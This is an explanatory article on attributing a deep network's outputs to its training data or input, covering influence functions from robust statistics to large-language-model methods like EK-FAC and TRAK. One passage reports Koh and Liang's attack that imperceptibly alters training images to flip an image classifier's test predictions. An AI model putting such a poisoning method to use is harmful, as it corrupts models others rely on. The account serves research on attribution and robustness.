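# Explaining single predictions of deep networks: influence functions and explanations that predict model outputs

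## Background: explaining one output by its training data or by its input

A local explanation describes why a machine learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. A deep neural network computes its output through many layers of simple arithmetic, and a complete record of that arithmetic would be correct but too long to read as an explanation. Researchers therefore look for something shorter. One approach traces the output back to the training examples. Its main tool, the influence function, estimates how the output would change if one training example had more or less weight. The other approach traces the output to parts of the input, such as a patch of an image or a sentence in a document, and treats an explanation as a rule that predicts how the model responds when those parts change. In both approaches, the input and output being explained are called the query.

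### A trained network and its loss

Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of course notes on neural networks, writes a network as a function f(w, x), where x is the input and w is the list of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training sets the parameters, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. For each training example, a loss function compares the network's output with the right answer and gives a number that is larger when the network does worse. Training lowers the average of these numbers over all the examples. With N examples, each one supplies a single term of that average, with weight 1/N, and one can use that term to study how the example affected the trained network.

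A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the network gives "all", "the", "your" and "that" the raw scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

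The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. If it was "that", the loss is about 2.53. A model that had put all its probability on the right token would have a loss of zero. The probability of a longer passage is the product of its token probabilities, so the loss of the passage is the sum of its token losses. This gives a single number for a whole answer, which the methods for explaining it require because they measure changes in one number. Language models usually pick their tokens at random according to these probabilities, so an explanation can account for the probability of an answer but not for why that answer was drawn instead of another.

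### Gradient and curvature

Suppose a network had only one parameter, w. A plot of its average loss against w might show a valley. The slope at the current value of w is the gradient, and a positive slope means raising w raises the loss. Gradient descent, the basic training method in the Princeton lecture notes *Gradient-based Optimization and its Analysis*, moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the slope again and repeats. At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero, so w stops changing.

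Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. It is high in a narrow, steep-sided valley and low in a wide, flat one. Near a floor at w = m, the loss is roughly a constant plus ½a(w − m)², where a is the curvature. Adding a term λw tilts the whole curve slightly and moves the floor to where the slope a(w − m) + λ is zero, which is at w = m − λ/a. With λ = 1, the floor moves by 0.1 in a valley with curvature 10 and by 0.5 in a valley with curvature 2. Grosse illustrates this with a curve that has one sharp minimum and one flat one. The same tilt shifts both to the left, and the flat one shifts further.

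Putting a little more weight on one training example tilts the average loss in this way. The size of the tilt depends on the example's gradient, and how far the parameter then moves depends on the curvature of the loss over all the examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe the curvature term as the "resistance" of the other training points. The influence formula divides the example's gradient by this curvature for all the parameters at once.

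With many parameters, the gradient becomes a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The curvature becomes a square matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes. Dividing by the curvature becomes multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so it is too large to write out or invert directly.

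Another problem, besides size, is that the valley picture is exact for a loss that is a quadratic bowl, as in ordinary linear regression, but the loss of a deep network is not a bowl. Grosse notes that the Hessian of a trained network typically has many directions with zero curvature, because the network has more parameters than the task determines, and some with slightly negative curvature. Along a direction of zero curvature, λ/a has no finite value. The picture is therefore an approximation for deep networks, and its accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

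The same calculus works when the parameters are fixed and the input varies. Differentiating the output with respect to the input gives the rate at which the output would change as each pixel brightened or darkened.

### Local and global explanation

In The Gradient's *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Owen Shen uses two pictures to show the difference between explaining a model and explaining one of its outputs. Shen first trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Displayed as an image, the weights for the digit 3 roughly form a 3, and they apply to every input image. Shen then trained a neural network on the same digits and computed the gradient of its score for "three" with respect to the pixels of one image. That map also shows the rough curves of a 3, but it holds only for that image, and a different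 handwritten 3 gives a different map.

The weights are a global explanation and the gradient map is a local one. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a low-complexity model that approximates the network well on some region of inputs. A global explanation covers the whole region that matters for the task, while a local one covers a ball of radius r around one input. Whoever builds the explanation must choose the radius and the measure of distance. Neither choice is obvious for text, where there is no natural sense in which one sentence lies 0.3 away from another.

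The usual argument for settling for local explanations is that global ones are out of reach. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a global explanation consisting of differential equations for an epidemic, from which one can simulate the whole outbreak under any choice of rates. It says that such an explanation is often impossible for complex deep models, whereas an applicant can reasonably hope to learn why a bank refused a particular loan. The survey *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) adds that, close to one input, the prediction may depend on only a few features, perhaps even in a roughly linear way. However, an explanation of one refusal need not hold for the next applicant.

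### Two counterfactual questions

If a language model gives the wrong date when answering a question about a news article, we could ask which parts of the input led to that answer, or which training examples did. Koh and Liang drew this contrast in 2017. They observed that earlier work had mostly explained how a fixed model arrives at its predictions, by perturbing the input or by fitting a simpler model to the original model's behavior near that input. They wanted to explain how the model itself came from its training data.

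Both questions are counterfactual, meaning they are about what would have happened if something had been different. The training question is what the loss on the query would have been if the training set had lacked a given example. The input question is how probable the same wrong date would have been, with the same parameters, if the article had lacked a given sentence.

This rules out some things that look like explanations. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a method for tracing a language model's answers to the text in its input, separates the sources that cause a statement from the sources that support it. If the model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong date, that sentence caused the date without supporting it. If the model had already learned a fact in training, a sentence that states the fact may support the answer, yet deleting it may make no difference. For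 training data, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) warn in *TRAK* that the visual similarity of two images does not fully capture the influence of one on a model's prediction for the other. A training example that resembles the query may have influenced the output, but the resemblance does not establish that it did.

The counterfactuals also need to be specified more precisely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John, which changes the meaning of a sentence that was meant to stay the same. In an image, one can blur a region, paint it a constant colour or fill it with noise. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, argue that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on the meaning of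 such a change. On the training side, the same data can produce different networks, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, therefore distinguish how a newly trained model would behave on average without the example from how this specific model would have behaved without it if every random choice had stayed the same.

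### Explanations as predictions

Once the change is specified, both kinds of explanation take the same mathematical form. Each training example gets a weight, where 1 means that it counts as usual and 0 means that it is absent. F(weights) is the loss on the query after the model is trained with those weights. Ilyas and Engstrom illustrate this with linear regression, where the weights determine the fitted line and therefore the squared error at a test point. In that case F can be calculated from a formula, but for a large network each new value of F requires a training run. They therefore want an attribution method to provide a second function that is quick to compute and approximates F. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, pursue the same goal for many queries at once, with a table of estimates that has a row for each query and a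 column for each training example.

To explain an output by its input, Cohen-Wang and colleagues mark each input sentence 1 if it is kept and 0 if it is removed, and let F be the resulting probability of the original answer. They approximate F with a linear surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one. The surrogate predicts the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a probability p must lie between 0 and 1, while its log-odds can take any value. In an invented example, the surrogate has a baseline of −1 and gives three sentences the scores 3, 0.5 and −0.5. With all three sentences present, it predicts log-odds of 2, a probability of about 0.88. Without the first, it predicts −1, a probability of about 0.27. The scores are the explanation, and anyone can check the 0.27 by deleting the first sentence and running the model.

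Park and colleagues use the same addition for training data, predicting the output for a subset of the training set by summing the scores of the examples in it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of adding scores. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one alone may not change the answer while deleting both does, and no pair of fixed scores can reproduce that.

| | Explanation by training data | Explanation by input |
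|---|---|---|
| What varies | The weights on training examples, down to zero for removal | Parts of the input, such as sentences or image regions |
| What stays fixed | The query and the training procedure | The trained parameters |
| What the simple function predicts | The query's loss after training on the changed data | The model's output on the changed input, such as the probability of its original answer |
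| What supplies the true answer | Retraining the model | Running the model again |

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) go further in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that the two research traditions differ mainly in perspective, since both rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. For example, they pair LIME, which fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered versions of one input, with datamodels, which fit a linear model to the outputs of networks trained on different subsets of the data. The two traditions do seem alike in form, but the last row of the table shows a practical difference. Running a model again on a shortened article takes little compute, so an input explanation can be fitted to the model's actual outputs and tested on new ones. Retraining a large language model even once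 takes a great deal of compute, which is why so much work on training data tries to use derivatives instead.

To test either kind of explanation, researchers make a number of changes to the training data or the input, record the predicted and true output for each change, and measure how well the two lists agree, usually with a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of values fall along a straight line. It ranges from −1 for a perfect falling line, through 0 for no linear relation, to 1 for a perfect rising line. Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank in its own list and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It equals 1 whenever the changes are in the same order in both lists, however uneven the gaps between values.

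If the predictions are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the true outputs are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.89. Chen and colleagues evaluate with Spearman correlation but use Pearson in their derivation, arguing that the two rise and fall together when the values are approximately jointly normal. Neither is sensitive to scale, so a method that predicts every change in the loss at ten times its true size still scores 1 on both. A high correlation therefore shows that a method can tell large effects from small ones, but not that it gets their size right.

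## The influence formula, from robust statistics to neural networks

The derivative used in place of retraining comes from robust statistics, which studies how estimates behave when some of the data are wrong. In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) estimated that 5 to 10% of the values in a data set are usually wrong, due to problems such as copying errors and misplaced decimal points. Statisticians therefore want to know how far a single bad observation could move an estimate.

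### How far one observation can move an estimate

Frank Hampel introduced the influence curve in his 1968 thesis and then presented it in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974). It measures how an estimate, such as the mean, changes when a small share ε of extra data, all at one value x, is mixed into the distribution and the original data is scaled by 1 − ε. The influence curve at x is the change in the estimate divided by ε, in the limit as ε goes to zero. This is a derivative, so multiplying it by a small share gives the approximate effect of adding that share of data at x. One observation added to a sample of n has a share of 1/(n + 1).

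After the mixing, the mean is (1 − ε) times the old mean plus εx, so its influence curve is x minus the old mean, which grows without limit as x moves away from the old mean. *Estimates Viewed as Functionals*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, also derives the median's influence curve. For data from a standard normal distribution, it is about 1.25 at every positive x and −1.25 at every negative x. At x = 100, the influence on the mean is therefore 100, while the influence on the median is about 1.25.

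Hampel illustrates the contrast with ten measurements from a 1905 comparison of two sleeping drugs. Nine of them lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58 and the median is 1.30. Removing the 4.6 lowers the mean to 1.24, and writing it as 46 by mistake would have raised the mean to 5.72. The median is 1.30 in both cases.

A derivative describes only small changes. For large changes, Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, recommends looking first at the breakdown point, the largest share of arbitrarily wrong values an estimate can tolerate. This point is zero for the mean and one half for the median.

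Other statisticians reached similar derivatives while working on different problems. The jackknife estimates the variance of an estimate by omitting each observation in turn, recomputing the estimate and measuring the spread of the results. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, gave every observation a weight and lowered one weight slightly instead of setting it to zero. Suppose the estimate θ makes the average of some function h(x, θ) over the data equal zero. Jaeckel showed that the derivative of θ with respect to the weight on one observation is minus the value of h at that observation, divided by the average slope of h in θ. If h is the gradient of a loss, its average slope is the loss's average curvature, and the derivative is the influence formula for a model with one parameter.

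Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, took up deletion itself, for regressions with several coefficients. Cook's measure, D, is the distance between the coefficients fitted with and without a given point, scaled by the uncertainty of the coefficients. Nobody has to refit anything, because for least squares an exact formula gives D from the full fit:

D = (t²/p) × v/(1 − v)

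Here p is the number of coefficients, t is the point's residual divided by its standard error, and v is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the point's input values are more unusual. A point can be influential because the model fits it poorly or because its input values are unusual. Cook lists four imaginary points that all have the same D, with (t, v) equal to (1, 0.9), (1.73, 0.75), (3, 0.5) and (5.20, 0.25).

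In a regression on employment data for 1947 to 1962, 1956 had the largest t, but 1951 had the largest D (0.61, compared with 0.23 for 1956), so a search for outliers alone would have missed the most influential year. Cook (1986) nevertheless thought the influence curve might be "more of a hindrance than a help" as a basis for such diagnostics, because it relies on the true distribution behind the data. The version now used for neural networks avoids this problem because it differentiates with respect to the weights on the actual training examples, as Jaeckel's does.

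### Deriving the formula

Koh and Liang applied this calculation in modern machine learning in 2017. Let L(z, w) be the loss on an example z with parameters w, let R(w) be the average loss over all N training examples, and let w* be the trained parameters, which minimise R. The derivation has five steps.

1. Give z a little extra weight ε. The new parameters, w_ε, minimise R(w) + εL(z, w). The example already has weight 1/N in the average, so setting ε to −1/N removes it.
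2. Write down the condition for the new minimum, which is that the gradient is zero there: ∇R(w_ε) + ε∇L(z, w_ε) = 0.
3. Expand to first order around w*. Let Δ be the shift w_ε − w*. The gradient of R at the new parameters is roughly ∇R(w*) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian, and ∇R(w*) is zero because w* is a minimum. In the other term, replace the gradient of z's loss at w_ε by its gradient g at w*. The error in doing so is about ε times Δ, which is negligible because Δ itself shrinks with ε. This leaves HΔ + εg ≈ 0.
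4. Solve for the shift: Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g.
5. Apply the chain rule. If q is the gradient of the query's loss at w*, the query's loss changes by about qᵀΔ, or −ε qᵀH⁻¹g. The notation qᵀ means that the lists are multiplied entry by entry and summed, so the result is one number.

The influence score is qᵀH⁻¹g. Setting ε = −1/N in the last step shows that removing the example changes the query's loss by about the score divided by N. If the score is positive, removal raises the loss, so training on the example had lowered it. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign from step 5 in their definition of influence, so a helpful example has a negative influence on the loss. Their plots show the negative of that quantity, so helpful examples appear as positive.

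The derivation rests on three assumptions. Step 3 requires w* to be a true minimum, so that ∇R(w*) is zero and drops out. It also requires the loss to be twice differentiable. Step 4 requires an invertible Hessian, which Koh and Liang guarantee by assuming that the average loss is strictly convex, with upward curvature in every direction and therefore only one minimum. Linear and logistic regression with a small penalty on large parameters meet all three conditions, but deep networks generally do not.

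### An example with four numbers

Even when every assumption holds, the formula gives only a first-order approximation to the effect of removing an example, because removal is a finite change. A one-parameter model shows how large the error can be. Suppose the training set is 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model is a single number w, and the loss on a value x is ½(w − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, w = 4. The gradient for each example is w − x, which at w = 4 is −6 for the 10, and the curvature is 1.

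For a query at 1, the gradient is 4 − 1 = 3. The influence score of the 10 is 3 × (−6) = −18, and dividing by 4, the number of examples, gives a predicted loss change of −4.5 when the 10 is removed. Refitting the mean to 1, 2 and 3 gives w = 2, and the query's loss falls from 4.5 to 0.5, a true change of −4. For a query at 3, the gradient is 1 and the predicted change is −1.5, but the true change is 0 because the loss is 0.5 both before and after the removal.

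The formula makes two errors here. It moves w by −6/4 = −1.5, but w really moves by −2. The Hessian still includes the curvature from the 10, which is a quarter of the total. After the removal, only the curvature from the other three examples remains, and dividing −1.5 by this remaining 0.75 gives −2. Equivalently, *Estimates Viewed as Functionals* treats deleting one of n observations as a step of −1/(n − 1) along the influence curve, so the step size here should be 1/3 rather than 1/4.

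The other error arises because the formula treats the query's loss as a straight line, when it is actually curved. On a line of slope 3, a move of −2 would change the loss by −6. The curvature adds ½ × 2² = 2, so the actual change is −4.

| Query | Gradient at w = 4 | Predicted change | Correct shift, still a straight line | Added by the curve | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −4.5 | −6 | +2 | −4 |
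| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The two errors have opposite signs and largely cancel for the query at 1, but not for the query at 3. As w moves from 4 to 2, the loss on the query at 3 falls to zero when w reaches 3, then rises back to its starting value. A single slope measured at 4 cannot reflect this change in direction.

Both errors shrink quickly as the data set grows. With a hundred copies of each number, the formula predicts that removing one 10 will change the loss on the query at 3 by −0.0150, and the true change is −0.0149. Removing many examples together is again a large change. Koh and Liang left that case as an open question, giving the example of how all the patients from one hospital affect a model.

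For the query at 1, the scores of the training examples 1, 2, 3 and 10 are 9, 6, 3 and −18, which sum to zero. Scores always sum to zero at a true minimum, because the training gradients cancel there. Jaeckel proved the equivalent result for estimates in general. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor does not change the estimate, so the effects of the separate weights must cancel out. A score therefore measures an example's influence relative to the rest of the training set.

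### What the inverse Hessian adds

Leaving out the Hessian and comparing the two gradients directly, as qᵀg, takes less computation but doesn't account for how the other training examples respond. For example, a model with two parameters might have a Hessian with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. If the query gradient is (1, 0) and the training gradient is (0.5, 1), the plain product is 0.5, which suggests that the example helps. But the influence score is (0.5 − 0.8)/0.36, or about −0.83, so the example hurts.

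The reversal happens because, with this Hessian, the average loss rises least when the two parameters move in opposite directions. The training example mainly pushes the second parameter down, so the first rises to compensate, and that rise increases the query's loss.

Koh and Liang found this effect in a logistic regression that separated handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of small digit images. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian every training 7 counts as helpful for a test image of a 7 and every 1 counts as harmful. With the inverse Hessian, many of the harmful images were 7s. Under the model, these 7s differed so much from the test image that training on them made the model less likely to classify that image as a 7.

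The same experiment isolated the effect of the training loss. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so an image that the model classifies correctly and with confidence has almost no influence, however closely it resembles the query. When Koh and Liang dropped this factor, they overestimated the influence of many training images. Scores based on similarity alone, which leave out both the training loss and the Hessian, differed greatly from the influence scores.

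### Checking the formula against retraining

Koh and Liang first compared the predicted changes in the query's loss with the results of retraining for a logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. They chose a misclassified test image and removed the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. This model satisfies the assumptions, so the result mainly confirms that removing one image in 55,000 is a small enough change for the formula to be accurate. The test would have missed any image with a large actual effect but a small predicted one, because that image would not have been among the 500.

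They then deliberately broke the assumptions with a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images. They trained it on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps and stopped before it converged; another 500,000 steps would have lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, meaning the loss did not curve upward in every direction, so they added a damping term of 0.01 to its diagonal. For the 100 most influential images, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

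For years this was the main evidence that influence functions work on neural networks, but it covers a narrow case. The network had 2,616 parameters, fewer than the logistic regression, because Koh and Liang had to retrain it many times. A language model with a billion parameters is nearly 400,000 times larger. After removing an image, they also continued training from the already trained parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting from scratch. This keeps the network near the point where they had computed the gradients and the Hessian, whereas a fresh start could have led to very different parameters.

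The appendix to "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" explains why influence scores can still be useful when training stops early. Away from a minimum, the gradient ∇R(w*) is not zero, so a single step toward the minimum of the reweighted loss has two parts. One follows the leftover gradient and is the same whichever example is removed. The other depends on the example, and the influence formula tracks this part. The predictions may therefore be off by a roughly constant amount and still rank the examples correctly. However, the argument assumes that the parameters are already close to a minimum.

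The remaining assumption, that the loss has two derivatives, failed for a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss. This loss is zero once an example is on the correct side by a sufficient margin, and rises in a straight line below that margin. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, so it doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink, and the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. Koh and Liang kept the trained model but replaced the kink with a smooth bend when they computed influence. The correlation between the predicted effects and those of actual retraining was 0.95 with a very tight bend and 0.91 with one a hundred times looser.

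### Early uses

The applications in the 2017 paper all used either convex models or a deep network in which Koh and Liang retrained only the last layer. One compared two classifiers of dog and fish photographs, each trained on 900 images per class. The first was Inception v3, a large image network, with every layer frozen except the top one. This amounts to logistic regression on the frozen layers' features. The second was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which compares images by their distance in raw pixels.

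Both models correctly classified the same test image as a fish. For the support vector machine, the influence of a training image fell as its pixel distance from the test image grew, and nearby fish images mostly helped the prediction while nearby dog images mostly hurt it. For Inception, pixel distance mattered much less. Its two most helpful training images had the distinctive look of a clownfish, as did the test image, and some dog photographs were also among the most helpful. Two models can give the same correct answer for different reasons, and comparing their accuracy would not show this.

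Koh and Liang also used influence to attack the Inception model. They differentiated the query's loss with respect to the pixels of a training image to find the change that would increase that loss the most. They took a small step in this direction, retrained the top layer, and repeated the process 100 times. The altered images were identical to the originals after rounding to 8-bit pixel values. The model had originally classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped 335 of those 591 predictions (57%), altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. This is fairly strong evidence about influence, since the model was retrained on the altered images and its predictions changed. The attack worked best on training images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, where the loss was already high.

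The hospital case tested whether the formula could identify a known cause of wrong predictions. A logistic regression, trained on 20,000 diabetic patients with 127 features each, predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data contained 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so 3 of the remaining 4 had been. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. Inspecting its coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child.

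Influence scores did reveal it. For one randomly chosen misclassified child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The one who had not been readmitted had helped the prediction, and the other three had hurt it. Few real faults are concentrated in so few examples, though. When thousands of examples each contribute a little to an error, no small group stands out at the top of the ranking.

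The last experiment used influence to find wrong labels without any query from outside the training set. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, flipped the labels of a random 10%, and trained a logistic regression on the words. They then scored each email by its influence on itself, gᵀH⁻¹g, which estimates how much the loss on that email would rise if it were left out of training. A high score means that the model fits the label mostly because it was trained on that email, as expected when a label contradicts the rest of the data. Over 40 repetitions, a simulated reviewer who checked the highest-scoring emails first found the flipped labels sooner than one who started with the highest training loss or checked at random. Correcting those labels also restored more of the model's accuracy for the same number of checks.

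## Computing influence for models with billions of parameters

The logistic regression that Koh and Liang trained on handwritten digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries, and an ordinary computer can store and invert it. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take four million terabytes, and inverting the matrix would take on the order of 10²⁷ operations, or about 30,000 years on a processor that does 10¹⁵ operations per second.

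Computing the influence score qᵀH⁻¹g requires only the vector H⁻¹q, which has one number per parameter, and not the whole inverse. One can compute this vector once per query and then multiply it by the gradient of each training example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, count working in this order among the main advantages of influence functions over retraining. Finding H⁻¹q and computing a gradient for every training document still take a lot of computation.

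### Solving for one vector at a time

Koh and Liang computed H⁻¹q using only products of the Hessian H with vectors. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Automatic differentiation can compute Hv for one training example in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without writing out H.

The conjugate gradient method uses these products to search for the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − qᵀt. At the minimum, Ht = q, so t is the vector we want. An exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, though far fewer usually give a good approximation. The method needs upward curvature in every direction, since otherwise there is no minimum. Each step also goes through the whole training set, which is too slow when the set is large.

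LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, uses a series instead. For a single number h between 0 and 2, 1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … With h = 0.5, the running totals 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … approach 2. The same series works for a matrix. The estimate starts at q, and each step multiplies it by I − H, where I is the identity matrix, and adds q. A step can use the Hessian of one randomly drawn training example in place of H, because the random choices average out. The method requires first scaling the loss down so that no curvature exceeds 1.

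The series converges slowly in flat directions. With h = 0.01, it takes about 460 terms to come within 1% of the correct value, 100. Adding damping of 0.1 reduces this to about 40 terms, but the series then converges to 1/0.11, or about 9. Damping therefore speeds up convergence but also shrinks the influence that passes through flat directions.

For their digit classifier, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten runs of 5,000 steps each, fewer steps in total than there were training images. A single run was enough to identify the most influential images. For a large language model, each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient, a run may need thousands of steps, and the whole computation must be repeated for every new query.

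### The Gauss-Newton approximation

Neither solver works if the Hessian has negative curvature, as it often does in deep networks. With h = −0.1, for example, the terms of the series grow. A common remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters.

For a network with one parameter w, output w² and loss ½(w² − y)², where y is the target, the second derivative of the loss is 4w² + 2(w² − y). The Gauss-Newton version keeps only 4w². At w = 1 and y = 1, both equal 4. If y is 4 instead, the second derivative is −2, but the Gauss-Newton value is still 4. The two agree when the network fits its training examples well, but can differ in sign when it doesn't. The Gauss-Newton value is never negative, so any positive damping makes the matrix invertible.

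### Splitting one large inverse into two small ones

The Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse developed in 2015 to speed up training, shrinks it by making two assumptions. The first is that different layers don't interact, which leaves a separate block for each layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has 10¹² entries.

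The other assumption is that, within a block, the activations of the inputs are independent of the gradients at the outputs. The gradient for the weight from input i to output j is aᵢsⱼ, where aᵢ is the activation of the input and sⱼ is the gradient at the output. For a language model, each entry of the block is the average product of two such gradients, computed on tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. Assuming independence, K-FAC splits this average into the average product of two activations times the average product of two output gradients. The activation averages fill a matrix A with a row for each input, and the gradient averages fill a matrix S with a row for each output.

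In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the block is a 4 × 4 matrix, but A and S are each 2 × 2. To multiply a gradient by the block's inverse, one writes the gradient as a matrix V, with a row for each output and a column for each input, and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A⁻¹ | 1, −1 | −1, 2 |
| S | 1, 0 | 0, 4 |
| S⁻¹ | 1, 0 | 0, ¼ |
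| V | 1, 0 | 0, 4 |
| S⁻¹VA⁻¹ | 1, −1 | −1, 2 |

Multiplying the last matrix by S on the left and A on the right gives back V, so applying the two small inverses gives the same result as applying the large one. In the layer with a million weights, this replaces a matrix of 10¹² entries with two of a million entries each, and inversion takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations instead of about 10¹⁸.

The independence assumption can misjudge the curvature. Suppose that for one weight, a² and s² are both 4 on half of the tokens and both 1 on the other half. The true average of a²s² is 8.5, but the product of the separate averages is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, averages a²s² directly and gets 8.5. For a larger layer, it combines the eigenvectors of A and S into as many directions as there are weights, and measures the average squared gradient along each one. This corrects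 the estimated curvature along each direction but doesn't change the directions.

EK-FAC needs about three times as much memory as the weights of a square layer, and proportionally more if a layer's numbers of inputs and outputs differ greatly. It requires fitting only once per model, after which each query takes a few matrix multiplications. Grosse and colleagues used it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for the largest model in earlier influence work. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

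The test of EK-FAC compared its scores with the results of mild further training that penalises movement away from the trained parameters and outputs. On several small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC correlated with these results about as well as LiSSA did, and took far less time when there were several queries. Both correlated better than a plain product of gradients. This is good evidence that EK-FAC approximates the damped inverse well, but the test did not include retraining a model without the example.

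### Compressing the gradients

One can also shrink the gradients until the curvature matrix is small enough to invert directly. TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, does this in five steps:

1. Replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters. Classification then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to reduce it to k numbers.
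3. Multiply each compressed training gradient by itself to form a k × k matrix, add these up, and invert the sum. The score is the compressed query gradient times this inverse times the compressed training gradient, multiplied by one minus the probability that the model gives to the training example's correct label.
4. Average over several models trained on random subsets of the data, to smooth out the randomness of training.
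5. Set small scores to zero and move the rest toward zero.

With k = 4,096, the matrix has about 17 million entries, regardless of the model's size. The method relies on random projection roughly preserving the dot products of vectors. The typical error in the cosine between two gradients is about 1/√k, or 0.016 for this k, which is small relative to a cosine of 0.5 but larger than a cosine of 0.01.

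*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the whole algorithm. It shows that the linear approximation can introduce an error as large as the influence itself, and that projection adds more error when k is much smaller than the number of parameters, d. In the paper's bounds, projection multiplies an example's score by about k/d when the query is identical to the example, and by about √(k/d) when the query is unrelated. If k is a hundredth of d, the ratio of strong to weak scores therefore shrinks tenfold. TRAK can still separate very influential examples from weak ones, but its exact ranking may be wrong. The main proofs require a well-behaved Hessian and fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't directly cover large language models.

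The projection matrix can be too large to store. For a model with 8 billion parameters and k = 4,096, it would take about 128 terabytes, according to Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* Their method, LoGra, reduces this to about one gigabyte by using the same structure as K-FAC. It projects a layer's activations and output gradients separately and multiplies the results, so the full gradient never has to be held in memory. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, projecting each side to 64 numbers gives a compressed gradient of 4,096 numbers and requires two matrices of 64,000 entries each, rather than one of about 4 billion.

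Choe and colleagues defend this loss of information by comparing it to damping. Damping of strength λ multiplies the contribution from a direction with curvature c by c/(c + λ), so flat directions contribute little anyway. LoGra can use K-FAC's eigenvectors to keep the directions with the most curvature instead of choosing directions at random.

TrackStar, which Tyler Chang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also compresses each layer's gradients from both sides. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the method builds each layer's curvature matrix from the compressed gradients of both training examples and queries, which takes one pass over the training data. It then scales every corrected gradient to length one, so the score is a cosine between −1 and 1. Otherwise, a few documents with very large gradients could dominate the ranking for many queries.

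Because TrackStar normalises gradients, its cosine scores ignore their length. Gradients are short for examples that the model already predicts well, so a document that barely changed the model can still get a high score. The scores are useful for ranking documents but don't estimate how much the loss would change.

Gradient similarity takes the least compute of the options. It replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and compares the two gradients, with or without normalisation. This can give an influence the wrong sign, as in the earlier example with two parameters.

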